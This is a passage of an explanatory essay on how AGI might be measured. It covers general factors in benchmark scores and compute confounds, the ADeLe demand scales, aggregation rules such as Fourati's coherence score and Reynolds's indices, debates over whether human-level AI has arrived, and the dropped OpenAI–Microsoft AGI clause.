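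Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that specialised reasoning models had begun to differ from the rest, though he calls the result provisional. With only four models, the first component would explain at least half the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The 64% is therefore very weak evidence about how many dimensions the newer models have.

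### How compute can create a general factor

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Psychologists avoid such misleading correlations by comparing children of the same age. The equivalent for AI would be to compare models trained with similar amounts of computation, but most studies don't do this.

Here is a made-up example with eight models and two skills. Four models had a little compute and four had a lot.

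| Compute | Translation score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 |
| Low | 20 | 30 |
| Low | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 30 | 30 |
| High | 60 | 60 |
| High | 60 | 70 |
| High | 70 | 60 |
| High | 70 | 70 |

Within each group of four, the skills are unrelated, because a model that is better at translation is no more likely to be better at arithmetic. But across all eight models, both averages are 45. The difference between the groups adds 20² = 400 to the variance of each skill and to their covariance, while the differences within groups add only 5² = 25 to each variance. The correlation is

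400 ÷ (400 + 25) = 0.94

The first principal component of these two scores would explain (1 + 0.94) ÷ 2 = 97% of the variance. Compute has produced a "general factor" even though neither skill depends on the other.

Differences in release date and compute inflate the correlations Epoch AI finds between benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that its data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

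Model size alone probably doesn't explain everything. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and the average test had a loading of 0.81 on that factor. If size affected scores only through the general factor, an average test would correlate with size at about 0.81 × 0.54 = 0.44. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable then gives

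(0.73 − 0.44²) ÷ (1 − 0.44²) = 0.67

So correcting for size would reduce the average correlation between tests only from 0.73 to about 0.67. But size is a poor measure of compute, because compute also depends on how much text a model was trained on. Jin and colleagues found that training compute, with an adjustment for later training, explained 57% of the variance in scores on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. If compute explained as much of the variance in each of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, correcting for it in the same way would leave an average correlation of only (0.73 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) = 0.37. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two samples, but it suggests that compute could explain much of the general factor in machines.

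### Relatives, shared text and overlapping tests

Factor analysis works best when test-takers are independent, and language models aren't. Many are modified copies of a few *base models*, which companies release for others to train further. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Two larger samples gave similar results, so near-duplicates don't explain the general factor. But models with different names may share a base model, and unrelated models have usually learned from much of the same internet text.

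Jin and colleagues identified the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the leaderboard and analysed the descendants of the eight most common base models separately. Scores varied in much the same way for the descendants of five base models, but differently for those of the other three. A factor found in the whole leaderboard may therefore describe some families of models badly.

The benchmarks also overlap. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, the tests on American and European history correlated at 0.97, which is unsurprising because both require a model to read a long passage and answer multiple-choice questions about it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes from its single factor that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Such overlap can produce a single factor even if machines have several distinct abilities, just as ten vocabulary tests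 would give a strong general factor in people.

### What happens when one ability improves

Correlations alone can't show whether compute improves one general ability or many separate abilities at once, because benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, improving the underlying ability makes a model better at every task. In the contingent world, each improvement takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things.

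Training a model on one skill and then testing the others can help tell the two worlds apart. Jin and colleagues did this with IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The table shows scores before and after they trained four models on it:

| Base model | Following instructions | Reasoning (BBH) | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 46% → 49% | 5% → 5% |
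| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 54% → 55% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 61% → 63% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 53% → 52% | 13% → 12% |

Instruction-following improved by 17 to 47 points, while reasoning changed by no more than 3 points. This result is hard to reconcile with the extreme version of the deep world, in which a developer can't improve one ability without improving all the others. It is weaker evidence against a general ability that needs more than a little extra training to improve.

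Jin and colleagues also looked for an order among the abilities. People have modified each base model in many ways, and they treated these modifications as natural experiments. They split the benchmark scores of each base model's modified versions into independent sources of variation. They then looked for a sequence of three abilities in which each source directly changed one ability and could indirectly affect only those later in the sequence. The same three abilities had to explain the scores for every base model.

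The order they found was general problem-solving, then instruction-following, then advanced mathematics. General problem-solving depended mostly on the compute used to train the base model, whereas later training could easily change instruction-following. CHC theory has no such sequence, and it would be strange to say that a person's mathematical ability depends on how well they follow instructions.

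The sequence may reflect the tests more than mathematics. A model that ignores instructions may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in the wrong format, and Jin and colleagues warn that some gains on mathematics tests may come from following instructions better. In the table, training on instructions raised the mathematics scores of the two Qwen models by only 3 to 5 points and didn't help Llama. The sequence also fitted only four base models. The researchers excluded a fifth, which seemed not to share the pattern, and don't claim that the sequence applies to any others.

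### Intelligence or achievement?

Even a general factor that survived these corrections might not be intelligence. Ilić and Gignac call theirs "artificial general ability" because they aren't sure whether it reflects intelligence, which involves coping with new problems, or achievement, what a system has already learned. Their tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, history, law and medicine, and a model could do well on all of them because it was trained on more material. Similarly, a pupil from an excellent school may get better marks in every subject than an equally clever pupil from a bad one.

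In 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed telling the difference with a new set of IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. Programmers could add data and algorithms after seeing the tests in the easier version of the challenge, but not in the harder one. Ilić and Gignac think that recent language models may have partly met the harder challenge, since their developers aren't supposed to train them on benchmark questions. This seems generous, given how often such questions turn up in training data.

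In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Eva Szodorai conclude that the evidence so far favours achievement. They also propose using "artificial general intelligence" for the shared variance in AI systems' scores, as psychologists do with human general intelligence (g), rather than for a human level of ability. By that definition, a group of very weak models could show general intelligence if the models that did better on one test usually did better on the others. Meeting the definition therefore wouldn't show whether a machine can do what people can.

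Good tests of learning in unfamiliar situations could help decide whether intelligence or achievement is the better explanation. If models that scored higher on those tests also did better on exams, even among models with similar training, achievement would be a less convincing explanation. None of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used measured this kind of learning well.

A general factor also provides no information about abilities that every model in the sample lacks. If every model scores zero on remembering new information between sessions, the scores don't vary and the analysis can't use that test, just as CHC theory leaves out abilities that everyone has. A single strong factor may justify using fewer mathematics and coding benchmarks, but not leaving memory off the checklist.

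### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) avoids some of these problems by starting with the questions instead of the correlations between scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge.

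Each scale runs from 0, for almost no demand, to 5+, for anything beyond the hardest level in the rubric. A sum like 7 + 5 might get a 1 for quantitative reasoning, and an olympiad problem a 5. The process is automated. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version of ADeLe covers 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks, with 18 ratings for each question and 289,944 in total.

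The ratings can show what a benchmark measures. If questions in a reasoning test also demand a lot of specialist knowledge, a low score might come from weak reasoning or missing knowledge. If all the test's questions demand about the same level of reasoning, it can't distinguish models far above that level from one another.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, a researcher gives it questions with different levels of demand and calculates how often it succeeds at each level. Suppose a model gets these results for quantitative reasoning:

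| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97% | 88% | 62% | 38% | 12% |

The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, here about 3.5. The researcher repeats this for the other scales, and the 18 results form the model's profile. The questions used for one scale shouldn't make heavy demands on the others.

Suppose the same model has an ability of 2 in scientific knowledge, and a new chemistry question demands level 3 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge. Judging by this profile, the model can do the reasoning but doesn't know enough chemistry, so it will probably get the question wrong. We couldn't predict or explain that from a single benchmark score, such as 71%.

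For more precise predictions, the researchers train a separate program, called an *assessor*, on a model's past successes and failures. It receives the 18 demand levels of a question and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge on its own, because if a model gets 85% of questions right, always predicting success would be right 85% of the time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that the assessor also predicted well on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen, which matters more because ordinary benchmark scores are least useful there.

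Another advantage of ADeLe over factor analysis is that its scales don't depend on which models take the test. The correlations between benchmarks may change when stronger models arrive, but a level 3 question stays at level 3. Researchers can therefore compare models released years apart, even after the newer ones have reached full marks on the older tests.

But researchers chose the 18 abilities in advance, so ADeLe doesn't show that machines have 18 separate abilities. Hard questions often require high levels of several abilities at once, which makes the abilities difficult to tell apart. The rubrics also describe what a competent solver would need, but a model that finds a shortcut may not need it. The first version uses only text, so it can't measure vision or hearing.

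### From fixed scales to discovered skills

The 2026 follow-up, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extends the approach from what a system can do to what it tends to do, which DeepMind's ten faculties deliberately leave out. In the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's co-authors hopes this will help researchers test whether AI systems are safe, but acknowledges probably being biased in favour of the method.

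*SkillEval* (Arda, 2026) uses a language model to identify the skills each question requires, instead of using a fixed list. A statistical model from educational testing then estimates how good each AI model is at each skill. Arda applied this method to 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. In one experiment, Arda used the results to send each query to a cheap model capable of answering it. This cut costs by more than 60% and improved performance, so the skill profiles contained useful information that a single score would have missed. This doesn't show that the skills match human abilities, because a profile can help choose between models without describing how people think.

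A single scale is less convincing when the analysis includes people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places several levels of human performance on the same scale as AI models. Because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, it also tries four skill dimensions instead of one. A general factor might therefore be reasonable for ranking language models against one another but poor for comparing them with people.

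## From a profile of abilities to a verdict

To decide from a set of ability scores whether a system is an AGI, someone must choose whose performance is the standard, how close to it the system must come, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Depending on those choices, GPT-5's ten scores can place it more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way.

### Where each proposal sets the bar

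| Proposal | Whose performance is the standard | Pass mark | Can one ability offset another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | 100% | Not at 100% |
| Median profile, Burnell and colleagues | Adults who finished upper secondary school | Above the median on all ten faculties | No |
| 99th-percentile profile, Burnell and colleagues | The same adults | 99th percentile on all ten faculties | No |
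| Human-level intelligence, Chen and colleagues | Individual people | No exact threshold | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% signifies AGI. A system reaches 100% only by getting full marks on everything, so adding the scores, multiplying them or taking the lowest would all give the same verdict. The choice of method matters for measuring progress and for any pass mark below 100%. If the scores are added and the pass mark is 95%, a system could lose all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations and the point for adapting to a changed rule, and still pass.

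Burnell and colleagues' two profiles would set very different standards for AGI, though they don't call either one AGI. Half of all adults score above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer do so on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 would. But people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is about typical for cognitive tests, and scores followed a bell curve, one adult in 11 would score above the median on all ten. On the same assumptions, only about one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

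So even the median profile describes an unusually well-rounded person, and the 99th-percentile profile describes almost nobody. The median seems a much better standard for a system meant to match a human rather than surpass nearly all humans.

A rule that requires ten passes is also hard to meet because every test has some error. Suppose a system is slightly above the median on all ten faculties and has an 80% chance of scoring above the median on each test. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An examiner could allow for this by failing a system only when it is clearly below the median on some faculty.

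### GPT-5 under several rules

GPT-5's corrected scores, as percentages of the maximum for each ability, are 90 for general knowledge, 100 for reading and writing, 100 for mathematics, 70 for reasoning, 40 for working memory, 0 for memory storage, 40 for memory retrieval, 40 for vision, 60 for hearing and 30 for speed. Their arithmetic mean is 57.

Reynolds objects to giving all ten abilities the same weight. He suggests basing the weights mainly on how closely each ability is tied to the general factor, g, in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. His example gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and literacy 12% each, vision and hearing 8% each, storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. For GPT-5, in that order, this gives

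0.14×70 + 0.13×90 + 0.13×100 + 0.12×40 + 0.12×100 + 0.08×40 + 0.08×60 + 0.07×0 + 0.07×40 + 0.06×30 = 63.9

The score rises by 7 points, which is odd because Reynolds's main complaint about equal weights is that they give too little weight to GPT-5's worst failing, its inability to store new information. He argues that a system that can't retain anything new can't build on its experience, whereas a slow one can still learn. Yet his example gives storage less weight than equal weighting does, and only one percentage point more than speed.

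The trouble probably comes from using human data. Correlations between people's scores show which abilities vary together, but these people all have some long-term memory, so the correlations can't show what happens to a mind that has none. Reynolds calls his weights illustrative and hopes to replace them with results from experiments that weaken or improve one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

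Even a much larger weight would only partly solve the problem. If storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44, but a system with no storage and full marks in everything else would still score 70. In a weighted average, an ability is indispensable only if its weight exceeds the number of points a system can lose and still pass.

### Penalising an uneven profile

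Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the problem is averaging itself, which lets great strength in one ability hide a complete lack of another. He thinks a general intelligence has to be at least adequate at everything, because abilities depend on one another and a complicated system can often do no better than its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same point when they compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, but they still add up the scores.

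Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For ten scores,

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* gets smaller, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

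A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30, a harmonic mean of 18 and a lowest score of 10. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 on all four measures.

Fourati doesn't choose a single value of *p*. He averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Using the first published version of the scores, which had 50 for working memory, he gets 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. With the corrected scores, GPT-5 gets about 23.

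The next table applies the rules to GPT-5 and two hypothetical systems. One is GPT-5 with its storage score raised from 0 to 30, a case Fourati also considers. The other scores 0 on storage and full marks on everything else.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 for storage | Full marks except 0 for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 57 | 60 | 90 |
| Reynolds's weights | 64 | 66 | 93 |
| Fourati's coherence score | 23 | 54 | 38 |
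| Geometric mean | 15 | 54 | 25 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Fourati's rule ranks the imaginary systems in the opposite order from the plain mean. It places the system in the middle column, which is GPT-5 with a poor memory instead of none, above the one in the last column, which can see, hear, reason and work as well as a highly proficient adult for the length of a session. The rule seems to give storage far too much weight.

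As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24 than to 58. That agreement now looks like a coincidence, because by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5% on the same puzzles, and it probably still had no long-term storage as the AGI Score defines it. With a zero for storage, its coherence score could be at most 38, even with full marks for everything else.

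### What to do with a zero

The bigger weakness is how the formula handles zeros. If any score is zero, the product of the ten scores is zero, and so is the geometric mean, however high the other nine are. For negative values of *p*, the formula requires dividing by zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with 0.000001.

The result then depends on how large the tiny number is relative to the other scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15. If they run from 0 to 100, as in Fourati's formula, the same 0.000001 is relatively a hundred times smaller, and the mean is about 10. His published figure of 16 for the first-version scores fits the 0-to-1 scale.

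Fourati describes the replacement as a minimal detectable level of competence, but no memory test could detect a millionth of human ability. A replacement value of 1% would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 39 and its coherence score to 36. The published scores are in whole points, so the smallest nonzero storage score is 1 out of 10. Using that value would give a coherence score of 48 and a geometric mean of 49, up from 15 solely because of the choice of replacement.

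The result also depends on how the list divides abilities. CHC theory used to treat long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If the AGI Score did the same and averaged GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40, the combined score would be 20, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine abilities would be about 54 instead of 0.

The same thing happens inside each ability. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the parts of reasoning, GPT-5's score falls from 70 to 19, only because it scored zero on the card-sorting test, which is worth one point. With full marks on that test, it would have scored 76.

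Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious gap, but the best value of *p* depends partly on a factual question that nobody has answered. If most real work requires all ten abilities at once, the weakest one will limit the result and a strict rule makes sense. If most tasks require only three or four, a system with one bad gap can still do a great deal. Researchers could score several systems on the ten abilities, give them a wide range of real jobs, and see which value of *p* best predicts how well they do.

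### Abilities that last

Reynolds's second objection is that most evaluations don't check whether a system's abilities hold together over time and under strain, which he thinks general intelligence requires. If a system scored 70% on a reasoning test today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow, most evaluations would report the 70%. He proposes three indices, each running from 0 to 1, to measure how well abilities hold together.

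**Profile stability** measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The tester measures all ten abilities, then repeats the tests after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, with tools removed, or with the questions reworded. The tester correlates each new set of scores with the original set and averages the correlations to get *r*. The stability index is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2, so an average correlation of 0.8 gives an index of 0.9.

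If every score fell by half, the pattern would be the same and the index would still be 1, so Reynolds also reports how far the average score has dropped. The index is also undefined for any system whose scores are all equal, because a correlation needs scores that differ. This problem seems harder to fix, and it affects even a system with full marks for everything, which would certainly deserve to pass.

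**Durable learning** is closer to the AGI Score's concept of storage. The tester teaches the system new facts and procedures, checks that it has learned them, and tests it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. The index is the average share of the original score that the system retains across the three later tests. If a system scored 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, the shares would be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the index would be 0.5.

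**Error decay** measures whether the system gets better with feedback. It has up to five attempts at a hard task, and the tester may say no more than "incorrect, try again". Suppose its error rate goes from 80% to 50%, 60%, 30% and finally 20%. It has removed three-quarters of its errors, for an improvement of 0.75. But one of the changes was in the wrong direction, and accounted for 10 of the 80 points of movement, so Reynolds takes off an eighth:

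0.75 × (1 − 10/80) = 0.66

He combines the three indices with a geometric mean, so a system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.54 instead of the 0.67 an ordinary mean would give. He hasn't published results for a real system, and he says it is too early to set pass marks.

Durable learning is the most useful of the three. It would identify a system that remembers only what is still in its input, and unlike a test of phone numbers and limericks, it includes procedures that the system must carry out. Error decay also measures learning from feedback, which the AGI Score requires only in its one-point card-sorting test.

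Reynolds would also use repeated testing to decide which workarounds are acceptable. A tester would run the system with all its usual tools, then with damaged tools, then with none. A small drop in score, such as from 80% to 70% to 65%, would mean the tools help an ability the system already has, while a large drop, such as from 80% to 45% to 20%, would mean they replace a missing one. This is clearer than judging each workaround by how it works, but it may be too strict. A very short-sighted driver would fail the test without her glasses, yet people still consider her able to drive. A workaround should be acceptable if it is always available when the system needs it.

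### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen and colleagues think checklists like these require too much. According to Johnson, Chen calls it a common misconception that an AGI has to know everything and solve every problem, since no individual human can. He argues that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current language models.

Their article gives no pass mark either. Daily Nous quotes its claim that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", and that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

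They are not troubled by some of the defects that lower a model's score elsewhere. Models state false things confidently, but people have false memories and do the same. Models need far more examples than children to learn a concept, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. Models don't set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly and did nothing unprompted. The chess example directly contradicts Chollet's view that intelligence lies in how efficiently one learns.

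Like the example of Hawking, this is a strong argument against treating every checklist item as necessary. It may apply even to the gap that lowered GPT-5's score the most. David Duffy, a commenter on the Daily Nous page, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that can leave people unable to form lasting memories. He doesn't think such deficits stop someone from being generally intelligent.

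It is weaker as an argument that models have reached the human level, because it excuses their gaps one at a time. Some intelligent people are deaf, some can't form new memories, and some are very slow, but it doesn't follow that a system with all of these problems at once matches a human. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome may also be intelligent but unable to live alone or hold down a job. Being intelligent is different from being able to do what people ordinarily do, and AGI usually means the second.

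Daniel Story, commenting on the same page, thinks the article shifts between the two. Its opening definition is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but it later calls it an anthropocentric bias to require the tasks that involve moving a body. He says a disembodied alien might be highly intelligent and still not meet that definition. The article could fix this by leaving movement out of the definition, as the AGI Score mostly does. It would then have to explain why the remaining tasks are the right ones, which is what the checklists are meant to do.

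Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that matching results can hide different kinds of judgement. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while models gave firm answers even when the material was labelled as uncertain. This is better evidence than a general complaint about benchmarks, because it identifies a situation in which models should do worse. They add that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and check their work. Those claims date from early 2026 and may no longer describe the strongest systems.

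*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) rejects the comparison with people altogether. Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, whereas engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text. In his view, predicting text is enough to explain what the models do, without supposing that they understand anything. He says that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that this known mechanism can't fully explain.

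This demands too much because no machine could ever pass. A computer's behaviour always follows from its program and inputs, yet Vannacci says AGI isn't impossible in principle. "It predicts text" also explains very little. It is equally true of a model that solves a new mathematical problem and one that gets it wrong, so it can't account for the difference.

### What a human list leaves out

A checklist of human abilities can also underrate a machine. The AGI Score only measures ability up to the level of a proficient adult, so a model that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that can do competition algebra and calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that current systems are far smarter than people at some specific tasks, but the score excludes that extra ability by design. DeepMind's percentiles have a ceiling too, because a system can't outperform more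 than 100% of the sample.

Other abilities aren't on the lists because people don't have them. A language model can take in several books at once, or run as a thousand copies that divide up a job. Chen and colleagues mention that an octopus can control its eight arms independently. A checklist based on the essential abilities of an octopus would presumably include this, and every human would fail that item.

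Adding the machine-only processes that Burnell and colleagues expect to find would make a checklist describe the machine better, but it would also make the checklist a worse test of AGI because there would be no human results to compare against. Publishing these processes as a separate profile would be simpler. Readers could then see where a system falls short of a human and where it far exceeds one, which a single verdict can't show.

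Which abilities a system lacks may matter more than whether it counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, one that could attack power grids and financial systems, and one that could run the whole process of AI research without human help. A system might do one of these things and still fall short of AGI because it has no memory for faces or sense of rhythm.

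### Who can declare AGI

For a while, large sums of money depended on a verdict about AGI. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft (2025) said that it would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so. It would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

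OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it, so adding an outside panel was sensible. But a panel needs a criterion to check, and the best-known clue to the contract's definition was a reported threshold of $100 billion in profits. Expertise in human cognition would not have helped a panel verify profits.

The arrangement lasted about six months. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it hadn't changed (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

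The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, infers the same from the announced terms, which make the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The inference is convincing because the payments stop on a fixed date, whether or not anyone declares that AGI has been reached.

No company, government or scientific body now appears to have formal power to declare AGI. OpenAI's executives can say it has arrived, and ARC Prize can decline to agree even after an AI system gets a nearly perfect score on its test, but neither position binds anyone else.

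Aguilera Briones thinks that who decides what counts as AGI deserves as much attention as the definition. He would ask of any proposed standard who wrote it, who profits from a particular answer, who certifies the result, and who may change the standard later. He likens a company that sets its own threshold for AGI to a firm that writes the safety rules it has to follow. The threshold may be good, but outsiders have reason to doubt it.

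The two main checklists do only moderately well on these questions. The AGI Score has no official examiner to settle disagreements between graders. DeepMind wants independent checks, but it also develops the kind of systems its list would test. A government that wanted to attach a legal duty to AGI would have to choose its own list, pass mark and examiner. It might do better to attach the duty to a specific ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, which an AI system could acquire long before it passed a test for AGI.
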